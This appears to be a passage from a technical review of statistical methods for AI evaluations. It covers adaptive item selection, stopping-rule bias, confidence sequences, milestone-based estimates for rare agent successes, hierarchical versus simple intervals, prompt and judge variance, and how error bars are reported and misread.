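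*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* reports that adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 95%. Reliability here is 1 minus the error variance divided by the variance of the estimated abilities. The experiment used 200 simulated test takers with normally distributed abilities, so it shows the savings when the model's assumptions hold. The reported total of 31 questions for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench also looks too low. In the Rasch model that the paper uses, 31 questions provide at most 7.75 units of information, which leaves an error variance of at least 0.13. If the true abilities have a variance of 1, reliability could then be at most about 89%, and reaching 95% would take at least 76 questions.

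A large question bank matters too. In the same experiment, the number of questions needed to reach the target with the full bank of 5,236 was not enough with a small bank, because the small bank ran out of questions at the right difficulty. This limits adaptive testing for agents, whose benchmarks often have fewer than 100 tasks. For those benchmarks, extracting more information from each run may help more. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) combines an item response model with summaries of what agents did during their runs. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, this method predicted a system's score to within 10 points on average for $2, down from $10–40.

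### Deciding how many runs are enough

An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues ended a test when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model on the benchmark HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through, so any fixed number of items would have been more than needed early on or too few midway.

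Mustahsan and colleagues propose tracking the intraclass correlation when running the same items repeatedly. This is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between items. They recommend 8 to 16 runs per item for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the estimated correlation stabilized at about those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs per item to 0.56 with 64.

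Most of this decline seems to come from the formula. The paper estimates the between-item variance B as the variance of the items' observed pass rates. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, it does not subtract the within-item variance W divided by the number of runs, so its estimate is too high when there are few runs. With the values of B and W implied by the 64-run results, the formula should give about 0.64 for two runs and 0.58 for eight, close to the reported 0.65 and 0.59. The match is looser on the hardest level, where the formula should give 0.48 for two runs but the paper reports 0.43. The subtraction would remove this bias without more runs.

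The number of runs needed for a stable correlation is in any case not the number needed for a precise score. The paper's variances imply these standard errors for generalized accuracy:

| System and GAIA level | Items | 1 run | 4 runs | 8 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hardest level | 26 | 4.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5, middle level | 86 | 5.4 points | 4.8 points | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |

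Four runs per item achieve most of the possible improvement in both cases.

### How a stopping rule biases an average

Suppose an evaluator stops testing an item at the first success or after two attempts, and the true success rate is 0.5. There are three possible records:

| Results | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.50 | 1 |
| Fail, pass | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fail, fail | 0.25 | 0 |

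Suppose a model passes an item half the time, and the item gets a second run only if the first fails. The expected average of its runs is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.625. This is too high because a second run can raise the average after an unlucky failure, but no second run follows a lucky pass. For a success rate of p, the bias is p(1 − p)/2, and testing more items doesn't reduce it. If only items that pass the first run get a second, the expected average is 0.375.

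Pooling the runs of all items removes the bias if every item has the same success probability, since the expected totals are 0.75 passes and 1.5 runs per item. If success probabilities differ, the pooled pass rate is still biased, because harder items get more runs. For example, if half the items have a success probability of 0.95 and half 0.05, the pooled pass rate tends towards 36.5%, compared with a true average of 50%.

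### Inverse-probability weights

One remedy is to divide each result by the probability of sampling its item. If an adaptive method is four times as likely to choose an item as uniform random sampling would be, each result from that item counts a quarter as much. This weighting makes the average unbiased without requiring a model of the items.

The method only works if every result had some chance of being collected. In the example, a second run after a pass has no chance. The evaluator could instead make that run 20% of the time and count its result five times. Averaging the first result with the weighted second result, which counts as zero if there was no second run, then gives an expected value of 0.5. However, this average has a variance of 0.375, while the first result alone is also unbiased and has a variance of 0.25. Large weights can easily lose more precision than the adaptive design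 gained.

Greedy selection and the usual adaptive tests always take the item with the highest value, so the other items have zero probability of being selected and weighting is impossible. Thompson sampling is random, but it may almost never choose an item that looks settled. An evaluator can limit the weights by choosing the item uniformly at random in, say, 10% of runs, which keeps each weight to at most ten times what it would be under uniform selection.

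### Confidence sequences

Stopping rules also affect intervals. If an analyst computes an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of runs and stops as soon as the interval excludes a certain value, it will exclude that value about 19% of the time even when the value is the true one. A confidence sequence prevents this by giving an interval after each run, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The analyst can then check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

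If all runs have the same success probability p, you can calculate a confidence sequence from a posterior by including every value of p whose posterior density is more than 1/20 of its prior density. The ratio of prior to posterior density at the true p starts at 1, and after any sequence of results its expected next value equals its current value, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence sequence therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true value, whatever the prior.

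The drawback of a confidence sequence is a wider interval. With a uniform prior and 7 passes in 10, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.27 to 0.96, while the credible interval is 0.39 to 0.89. After 20 passes in 20, the lower bound is 0.74 for the confidence sequence and 0.84 for the credible interval.

This suits safety tests that a system must pass. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) calls such an evaluation reliable if a system whose risk exceeds the limit passes with no more than a chosen probability. If the evaluator declares a pass only once the whole interval in a confidence sequence lies below the limit, that probability is at most 5%, no matter when testing stops. The simple formula above also works for an average over items if each run uses a freshly drawn random item. If items are chosen adaptively, the evaluator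 has to build the sequence from weighted results instead.

### Why a posterior can ignore the stopping rule

A Bayesian analysis needs no such correction if its model is right. The probability of a complete record is the product, over all runs, of the probability that the rule led to that run, given the earlier results, and the probability of its outcome, given p. The first probability doesn't depend on p, because the rule used only recorded results, so it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. For example, one failure followed by one pass has the likelihood (1 − p) × p whether the evaluator planned two runs or would have stopped at the first success. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(2,2) in both cases.

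This is why Kher and colleagues can say their posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the next run. The argument holds only if the analysis includes every result the sampling rule used. It fails if the evaluator leaves out the pilot runs, or if someone reads the transcripts and abandons tasks that look hopeless for reasons the model does not include.

"Valid" here means valid on average over the prior. If success rates really are spread evenly from 0 to 1, items that stop after a single pass have an average success rate of 2/3, which equals their posterior mean. At a fixed true rate p, however, the expected posterior mean depends on the stopping rule. When p is 0.5, it is 0.521 under the rule that stops at a first success and 0.500 if every item is run twice.

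Coverage at a fixed true rate can fall further. With large batches and a uniform prior, credible intervals are nearly the same as ordinary confidence intervals. If the true rate is 0.5, checking the interval ten times and stopping the first time it excludes 0.5 would therefore reduce coverage to about 81%. With no limit on the number of runs, the interval would be certain to exclude 0.5 eventually. Average coverage over the prior would still be 95%, because a uniform prior gives no special weight to rates at or very near 0.5.

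The disagreement is about which guarantee an evaluation needs. A team deciding where to test next may be satisfied with intervals that are right on average over plausible success rates. A regulator may not be, because a developer could keep testing until the interval falls below a safety threshold, which is most likely to mislead when the true rate is close to the threshold. Unlike a posterior alone, a confidence sequence protects against this.

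### When a wrong model chooses its own data

An adaptive design uses the same model to choose the data and to analyse them. If the model is wrong, the design may leave out the items that would reveal the error.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, ten of which are cybersecurity tasks that earlier systems almost never solved. A new system is unusually good at cybersecurity and passes 60% of those ten, but only about half of the other 90. An item response model with a single ability might place the ten tasks 4 log-odds above the system's level and so predict a 1.8% success rate on them. Under that model, each of these tasks has about one-fourteenth the Fisher information of a well-matched item, so an adaptive test of 50 items would probably choose all of them from the other 90. It would then report a small standard error and miss the system's skill at cybersecurity. A random sample of 50 items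 would include about five of the cybersecurity tasks, and the system would pass about three. Under the model, the probability of three or more passes in five is less than 1 in 10,000, so the analyst would notice that something was wrong.

Hofmann and colleagues also point out that items no model in the calibration data solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new system better than all of those models quickly reaches these items, and the test cannot rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the item parameters regularly. This problem is most likely to affect frontier systems, for which safety evaluations matter most.

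Avoiding unusual items is sometimes an advantage. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100-item tests drawn from the knowledge benchmark MMLU contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions with adaptive selection and 0.75 with random selection. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the algorithm seldom picks them. But a sound item that measures a different skill from the rest can also have low discrimination, so the algorithm would avoid it too.

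Adaptive designs are also more vulnerable to changes in the system during an evaluation. If a provider updates the system halfway through, cycling through all items spreads the effect evenly over them. An adaptive algorithm may have run some items only before the update and others only after it, and in a model with constant success probabilities, the change will then appear as a difference between items.

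Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen items helps with all of these problems. The results on those items give an unbiased estimate by themselves, and the analyst can check the model's predictions against them. Simulating the whole adaptive procedure in advance can show how it behaves when particular assumptions fail.

### Rare successes, milestones and expert help

Adaptive sampling is most tempting when successes are very rare, as they may be for dangerous tasks at the limit of an agent's abilities. If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 100 full runs will contain no success 37% of the time. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested two methods that Phuong and colleagues had proposed for such cases.

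The milestone method divides a task into steps, starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. Suppose the 1% success rate comes from two steps with a 10% chance each. With 100 runs of each step, the product has a standard error of about 0.43 percentage points. If each step takes half as long as the full task, those 200 runs take as long as 100 full runs, which would give a standard error of 1.0 percentage points.

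Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with 100 full runs on each of ten tasks that had a natural sequence of steps, mostly from GAIA. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the observed success rate was outside the 97.5% interval for one task. When they counted any correct final answer, it was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. Agents can reach the right answer by other routes, such as filling in a crossword in a different order, and the product of the milestone rates leaves those routes out. More runs would narrow the intervals but not remove this bias. The researchers expect the bias to be larger in realistic tasks with many possible routes, such as debugging a large codebase.

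In the expert best-of-N method, the agent proposes several next actions at each step. An expert goes through them from most to least probable and picks the first one that makes progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)). This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, and the correct weight would be the action's probability under the agent alone divided by its probability under the expert's selection.

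The method's weight is too small when most actions are good. Even if the expert always accepts the first proposal, each step multiplies the estimate by 1/2, so a task with ten such steps gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024. An agent that makes progress 90% of the time at each step would complete all ten in about 35% of attempts. In the experiments, the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the actual success rates. The errors in both methods therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

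*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines a case where the milestone method supported a very strong claim. Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini models ten times at each of four milestones of a task, and both models failed every run. With uniform priors, the upper end of the 97.5% credible interval for completing the task was below 1 in 2,700, from only 40 runs per model. The paper notes that this bound does not limit the error rate at any fixed true success probability. The bound also depends on the prepared starting points resembling the situations an agent would reach by itself, which runs from those points cannot test.

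## Whose intervals are right: simple and hierarchical methods on the same data

Luettgau and colleagues argue that simple standard errors are too small and lead evaluators to overstate what they know. Bowyer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the normal interval is too narrow in small samples, but they included only one small hierarchical model. Several other studies have applied simple and hierarchical methods to the same results, so we can see how far the intervals differ and why.

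### HiBayES's coding and reasoning results, recalculated

HiBayES's hierarchical model gives a 95% credible interval of 44% to 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 47% on the 1,257 coding items, and 83% to 85% for its 84% on the 6,768 reasoning items. Luettgau and colleagues plot these intervals next to the raw averages and their standard errors, and conclude that the standard errors are much too narrow and could mislead readers about the system's capabilities.

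This comparison is between one standard error and a 95% interval. A bar of one standard error on each side of an average covers only about 68% of a normal distribution, so it should be about half as wide as a 95% interval even when both methods are right. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 makes the two comparable, and the published figures are enough to calculate it. The standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53/1,257), or 1.4 percentage points, for coding and 0.4 points for reasoning.

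The same calculation works for the paper's second example, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on individual benchmarks. DS-1000 consists of data science programming problems, and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a text. The last column below is a recalculation that is not in the paper. For the four benchmark results, it uses the midpoint of the model's interval as the score.

| Result | Items | Model's 95% credible interval | Simple 95% interval, recalculated |
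|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coding | 1,257 | 44% to 49% | 44.2% to 49.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 6,768 | 83% to 85% | 83.1% to 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 34% to 40% | 34.0% to 40.0% |
| GPT-4o, DS-1000 | 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoolQ | 3,270 | 75% to 78% | 75.0% to 78.0% |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 3,270 | 80% to 83% | 80.2% to 82.8% |

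The intervals are practically the same because, with one run per item and no item effects, the model and the formula both treat the number of passes in a group as binomial. Only the prior and the other groups could make the estimates differ, and they have little influence on a group with a thousand items.

Luettgau and colleagues also criticise the simple approach for showing only whether a difference is significant, not how large it is. That is true of a p-value alone, but an interval also shows the size. The formula for two independent scores gives GPT-4o a lead of 13 points on DS-1000, with an interval from about 9 to 17, and 5 points on BoolQ, with an interval from about 3 to 7. Pairing the items would probably narrow both intervals.

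Another of their objections concerns the comparison between coding and reasoning. They use a paired t-test, which needs the same number of items in both domains, so the evaluator has to pad one list or discard part of the other. But the two domains contain different items, which can't be paired. The ordinary method for comparing two independent proportions works with unequal numbers of items. It puts the difference at 37 points, with an interval from about 34 to 40.

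### Weights decide the overall score

The two approaches disagree about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score only because they estimate different quantities. The simple estimate of 78% weights every item equally, while the hierarchical model's estimate is close to the 66% that comes from weighting the two domains equally.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could average the domain scores first, but they consider the resulting standard error unreliable. Its reliability depends on what the average is meant to describe. If it describes only these two domains, the standard error is half of √(1.41² + 0.45²), or 0.7 points, which gives an interval from about 64% to 67%. The model's interval for the overall score is far wider and spans the intervals of both domains. It describes the average level of a population of domains, of which coding and reasoning are two examples.

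Two examples provide very little information about such a population. Treating the two domain scores as a sample of two gives a standard error of 18.5 points. Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom requires multiplying that error by 12.7, so the interval would include every possible score. The model's interval is narrower because its priors supply the missing information, so a reader who relies on it is mostly relying on the priors.

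Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how much the average can depend on the weights, which they call an operational profile, meaning the share of each kind of task in actual use. In their data, GPT-4o answers about 91% of BoolQ items correctly but only 55% of items in RACE-H, a harder reading test. Its weighted average is 87% if RACE-H represents 10% of use and 59% if it represents 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same change only lowers its average from 89% to 85%.

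Weighting can also change whether a difference looks significant. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tests whether telling a system to act as a member of a particular profession helps with scientific tasks. When the analysis pools all 4,488 items and resamples items within each task, the estimated effect of the profession prompts is −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 0.4. When it weights nine tasks equally and resamples their averages, the estimate is −0.6 points, with an interval from −1.2 to just below zero. The second result is weak evidence because it rests on nine task averages, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow in samples that small.

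### Four methods on grouped data

When items come in groups, accounting for the groups widens intervals by very different amounts in different studies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research ideas from four language models in 1,200 pairs. The pairs come from 200 sets of scientific papers, and the six pairs from each set share the same background reading and four proposals. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single pairs, but the most common ranking across the 10,000 resamples stayed the same. In the tests of game-playing systems mentioned earlier, accounting for groups made the typical interval four times wider.

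Simple and hierarchical analyses often agree on the ranking even when they disagree on the uncertainty. Buran and Čadek found rank correlations of at least 0.995 between their binomial and beta-binomial results on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. But the standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty, which affects comparisons between systems with similar scores.

The most direct contest is *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. It compares four methods:

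- "naive" confidence intervals, which ignore the groups;
- a bootstrap over items;
- a cluster bootstrap over groups;
- hierarchical Bayesian models.

The study probably comes from the HiBayES team, since it adds its models to the HiBayES package and all five HiBayES authors appear together on the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems*. It applies the methods to question-answering benchmarks and to an agent benchmark, where it also tests them with less data.

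The naive intervals and the item bootstrap gave biased estimates, which could make differences between systems look significant when they are not. The cluster bootstrap takes the groups into account, but its point estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models gave less biased estimates on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable ones on the agent benchmark, where their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

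The cluster bootstrap works poorly with few groups. With only three, there are ten possible resamples, ignoring order, and one draw in nine consists of the same group three times. *Scientific Agents* regards the method as unstable with fewer than eight groups. An evaluation with so few groups needs either an assumption about how much groups differ, which a hierarchical model can provide, or an estimand that treats the groups as fixed.

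The stability result is harder to interpret, because an estimate can be stable and wrong. An analyst who always answered "no effect", for example, would give a perfectly stable estimate. If the shrinkage weight is 0.25 and the common average doesn't change, a partially pooled estimate moves only a quarter as far as the raw result when the data change. This is true whether or not the common average is a good guide to the group.

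Nobody knows the true effect of reasoning effort on a real benchmark, so it is impossible to measure a method's accuracy directly. A good substitute is to fit each method to a small part of the data and compare its estimates with the raw results on the rest. The claim of bias also needs a reference value, because a score that weights every item equally looks biased when compared with the average of the domain scores.

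### Narrower intervals from more assumptions

NIST avoids this confusion by comparing the methods separately for each estimand. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar point estimates, but their intervals differed. The usual interval was valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, a formula that uses repeated runs gave a narrower interval than the usual one, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

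These results contradict the claim that simple intervals are generally too narrow. The GLMM improved precision rather than correcting overconfidence. NIST also tested the methods on simulated data and reports that a GLMM can estimate generalized accuracy correctly with less uncertainty than the formulas.

NIST says this finding holds only if the GLMM is well specified, meaning that its assumptions match how the data arose. The usual assumption that item effects are normally distributed does not match agent tasks that nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Suppose 80% of tasks have a success probability of 0.02 and 20% have one of 0.98, and there are enough runs to measure each task's probability precisely. The true generalized accuracy is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98, or 21.2%.

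The tasks' log-odds are then −3.9 or 3.9, with a mean of −2.3 and a standard deviation of 3.1. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation peaks where there are no tasks and implies an average success rate of about 26%. Adding tasks would shrink the model's interval around 26%. A plain average needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and would settle at 21%. With 1,000 tasks, the plain average's 95% interval would extend only 2.4 points to either side, so the model's error of almost five points would matter.

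The extra assumptions matter even more when an analyst wants to know where the variation comes from. Hardy and colleagues applied four methods to the same agent benchmarks. They estimated that 1% to 11% of the variation came from some AI models doing better on particular tasks when they used the Bayesian models, and 40% to 57% when they used DISCO, a nonparametric method. They prefer the Bayesian figures because the data are unevenly spread over the groups, which they suspect distorts DISCO's estimates. Real data cannot show which figures are right. Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to trust a conclusion about the main sources of variation when all the methods agree, and otherwise to conclude that the benchmark has too little data to identify those sources.

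The Bayesian models gave broadly the same results as GLMMs fitted without priors, but showed the uncertainty more fully. On SWE-bench, the posterior for the variance between agents had a long tail of larger values, which a single best estimate leaves out. The tail pulled the mean up to 0.27, compared with a median of 0.19. On several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the variance between AI models reached zero, so the data were compatible with no lasting difference between the models.

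### Pooling that moves an estimate the wrong way

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a rival to HiBayES that replaces the single prior with a range of priors and reports how much the answer varies across them. To compare methods against a known truth, they simulated a system with four task groups in two domains and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. The smaller dataset had 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 items in the four groups, and the larger one had ten times as many. They used three sets of weights for the overall score: the true ones, the true ones with errors of up to 20%, and weights proportional to the number of items.

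The simplest comparison is between HiBayES and a model that gives every group its own uniform prior, without pooling. These are the distances between the posterior medians and the true rate, in percentage points:

| Weights | No pooling, smaller dataset | HiBayES, smaller dataset | No pooling, larger dataset | HiBayES, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Approximate | 1.20 | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
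| By number of items | 1.27 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Pooling increased the error in every row with the smaller dataset but made almost no difference with the larger one. The researchers conclude that pooling can introduce extra bias when data are scarce.

Pooling can bias the overall estimate. Take two equally weighted groups with true success rates of 40% and 80%, so the overall rate is 60%. Suppose pooling pulls each group's estimate toward a common average that is also 60%. The weight on the group's own data is 0.5 for the first group, which has few items, and 0.9 for the second. The pooled estimates will then average 50% and 78%, and the overall estimate will average 64%. This is too high because the first group's estimate moves up 10 points while the second's moves down only 2. Without pooling, the overall estimate would average 60%, but it would be noisier.

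The simulation is weak evidence that this happened, however, because the tables give one estimate per method and condition, while bias is an average error over many simulated datasets. The unpooled and pooled estimates were all too low with the smaller dataset and all too high with the larger one, as one would expect if chance variation in each dataset moved its estimates in the same direction. The extra error of about 0.3 points is also small compared with the uncertainty. Under the true weights, the 90% intervals ran from 54.9% to 60.6% without pooling and from 54.6% to 60.1% with it, and both contained the true rate.

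The study also doesn't show that HIP-LLM is better. With the larger dataset and the true weights, its table gives medians from 57.8% to 58.0% but a 90% interval from 58.3% to 60.2%. A distribution's median always lies inside its central 90% interval, so at least one of these entries must be wrong. With the smaller dataset, a fourth method, which used informative priors and no pooling, had the smallest errors of the single-prior methods. But the researchers had centred those priors on the true rates, which a real evaluator doesn't know.

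The priors in the HiBayES paper show more clearly how pooling could do harm. Its model for coding and reasoning gives the spread between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. If the spread were 0.1, two domains would typically differ by about 0.14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's domain scores of 47% and 84% correspond to log-odds of −0.12 and 1.66, a difference of 1.78. With thousands of items, the data outweigh the prior, and the domain estimates are fine.

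Ten items per domain would be too few to outweigh the narrow prior for the spread between domains. If the system passed 5 of 10 coding items and 8 of 10 reasoning items, this model would estimate about 63% for both domains, less than one percentage point apart, and an evaluator would learn nothing about the weakness in coding. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their method especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where such a prior determines the result. A wider prior for the spread would reduce the problem but also widen the intervals.

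### Variation that more items do not remove

If an evaluation never varied its prompt wordings or judges, neither a formula nor a hierarchical model can measure their effects. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured these effects by running the same items with many combinations of prompt, judge and temperature.

With N items and V prompt wordings, a simplified version of his formula for the variance of a score is

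σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V.

Adding items reduces only the first term. An evaluation with a single wording has V = 1, so σ²_prompt stays in full however many items there are, and the usual standard error leaves it out. For example, suppose a system scores about 50% and the choice of wording shifts its score with a standard deviation of 2 points. These are the results for a single wording, with one run per item:

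| Items | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.4 points | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 37% |

Coverage gets worse as the benchmark grows, because the interval shrinks around a score that depends on one prompt wording. A hierarchical Bayesian model without a prompt effect would do just as badly, since its interval is nearly the same as the simple one in samples of this size. Adding a prompt effect would not help if the data contain only one prompt, because the posterior for that effect would be the same as the prior.

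Messing's largest experiment used a safety benchmark, AILuminate. Four AI systems answered 36 prompts about topics such as self-harm and violent crime, which gave 141 usable answers. Three AI judges classified each answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12 in total. The judges agreed on most answers, but their disagreements about particular answers accounted for 44% of the total variance. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

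The usual standard error was 43% too small on this benchmark. Its intervals had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for the additional sources of variation. In another experiment, where judges rated political texts on a five-point scale, coverage was 49% for the usual intervals and 93% for the corrected ones.

Some of the omitted variation shrinks as the number of items grows, because judges' disagreements about particular answers partly cancel over many answers. Messing calculates that doubling the items in the safety benchmark would lower the variance by 38.7%. If all of the variance shrank with the number of items, doubling them would lower it by 50%, so about 23% of the variance does not depend on the number of items. Even with unlimited items, the standard error would still be nearly half its original size.

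On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the usual standard error was 57% smaller than the corrected one, yet the usual intervals still contained each system's average score over all the wordings 93% of the time. Messing explains that the wording made little difference for two of the three systems tested. The corrected interval also allows for the choice of system, which isn't a source of error for a reader who wants to know how one particular system performs. For that reader, the usual interval on MMLU was nearly right and the corrected one too wide. But Messing considers the usual interval unreliable for ranking systems with similar scores.

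The size of the problem also depends on the scale an analyst uses. Messing used a linear model of the pass rate for the safety benchmark. A GLMM on the log-odds scale raises the share of variance from judges' disagreements about particular answers from 44% to 87%, because 94% of the answers were safe and log-odds stretch differences between rates near 0% or 100%. The sources of variance ranked in the same order on both scales. An AI system produced his five wordings by rephrasing one instruction, so they may understate how much wordings by different people would vary.

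Three wordings and three judges, with no repetitions, would cut the standard error for the safety benchmark by 49% at nine times the cost of a single call per item. The full design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 3%. A pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. It can identify the largest source of variation, but it can detect the effect of judges only if it includes at least two.

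Messing estimated the components with restricted maximum likelihood, so this correction needs a hierarchical model but not priors or MCMC. With three wordings, his intervals based on the normal approximation covered the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, because three values are too few to estimate precisely how much wordings vary. A parametric bootstrap, which resamples from the fitted model, raised coverage to about 95%.

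Averaging over judges makes a score more precise but not necessarily more accurate. In an experiment with 50 texts about political institutions, Messing compared AI judges with the majority vote of nine people. Single combinations of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with that majority on 66% to 84% of the texts, with an average of 76%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, which was better than 73% of the single combinations. If all the judges make the same mistake on a text, averaging keeps it, and only a comparison with human ratings can reveal it.

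## What readers understand from each kind of result

A valid interval can still mislead a reader who has to act on it. Many readers of AI evaluations are not statisticians. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists as users of evaluation reports. Few of them will rerun an analysis, so their conclusions depend on how the evaluator presents the results.

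### Counts that anyone can check

Anyone can understand and check a result such as "the system passed 12 of 40 tasks". A reader can count the passes in the list of results, look at any that seem doubtful and see that the sample is small. A pass rate of 30% reported alone could come from 40 tasks or 4,000. Adding an interval shows how uncertain the rate is at that sample size. For 12 of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 18% to 45%.

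Most benchmark papers give no such interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. They came from six leading conferences, and most were from recent years up to 2024. In 16.0% of them, or about 71 papers, the researchers used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. Later accounts, and the review's own recommendations, often mention only tests, but the share that ran a test may be lower because the figure also covers uncertainty estimates.

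The figure is also approximate. One reviewer classified most of the papers. A second reviewer classified 46 of them, and the two agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52 across all the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show how often AI developers report uncertainty.

### Error bars without labels

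Developers who show error bars often don't say what the bars represent. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), an essay on his site Stats for Evals, argues that most of these bars extend one standard error on each side of the score. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers treat them as nearly certain to contain it.

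Suppose system A scores 60% and system B scores 66%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. It is therefore about 2.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.03. That is fairly good evidence that B is better, but it is far from certain. A chart of the two scores can mislead readers in either direction. With bars of one standard error (58% to 62% and 64% to 68%), B looks like the clear winner. With 95% intervals (about 56% to 64% and 62% to 70%), the systems look tied because the intervals overlap.

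If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. If their 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.006. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) warns that texts recommending the overlap test imply an error rate of 5% for 95% intervals, when the actual rate is below 1%.

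Even experienced researchers misread error bars. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals adjusted a figure until two means seemed just significantly different. Many had severe misconceptions, and they often failed to distinguish standard error bars from confidence intervals. Officials and managers with less statistical training are unlikely to do better.

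Arawjo found few error bars with clear labels. Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range", and Epoch AI identifies the bars on its interactive chart as standard errors in just two of the chart's views. Anthropic said it computed some bars by bootstrap sampling within problems, but did not say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The only labelled 95% intervals he found were on METR's chart of time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

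The label should also name the estimand. Resampling within problems keeps the problems fixed, so the bars show uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark and exclude uncertainty about new problems. In the opening example of 100 items with four runs each, the error bar could extend from 1.1 to 9.1 points on each side of the score, depending on the estimand and on whether the bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval.

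Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, drawn as bars that are solid within the 95% interval and fade at the limits of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. Readers tend to treat the ends of ordinary error bars as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. He bases his recommendation on experiments by Correll and Gleicher, who found in 2014 that people drew more accurate conclusions from fading bars than from ordinary ones.

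The most useful interval for a comparison is the interval for the difference. Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends an interval for the paired difference when the claim is that one system improves on another. Separate error bars for each system can't show the extra precision from pairing.

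### Probabilities that depend on a prior

Someone deciding whether to release a system usually wants to know how likely it is that the system has crossed a threshold. Only a posterior can justify a direct answer, such as "There is a 90% probability that the success rate exceeds 25%." Readers often misread a confidence interval as this kind of statement, and the Psychonomic Society's *The 95% Stepford Interval* notes that some researchers even advocate that reading.

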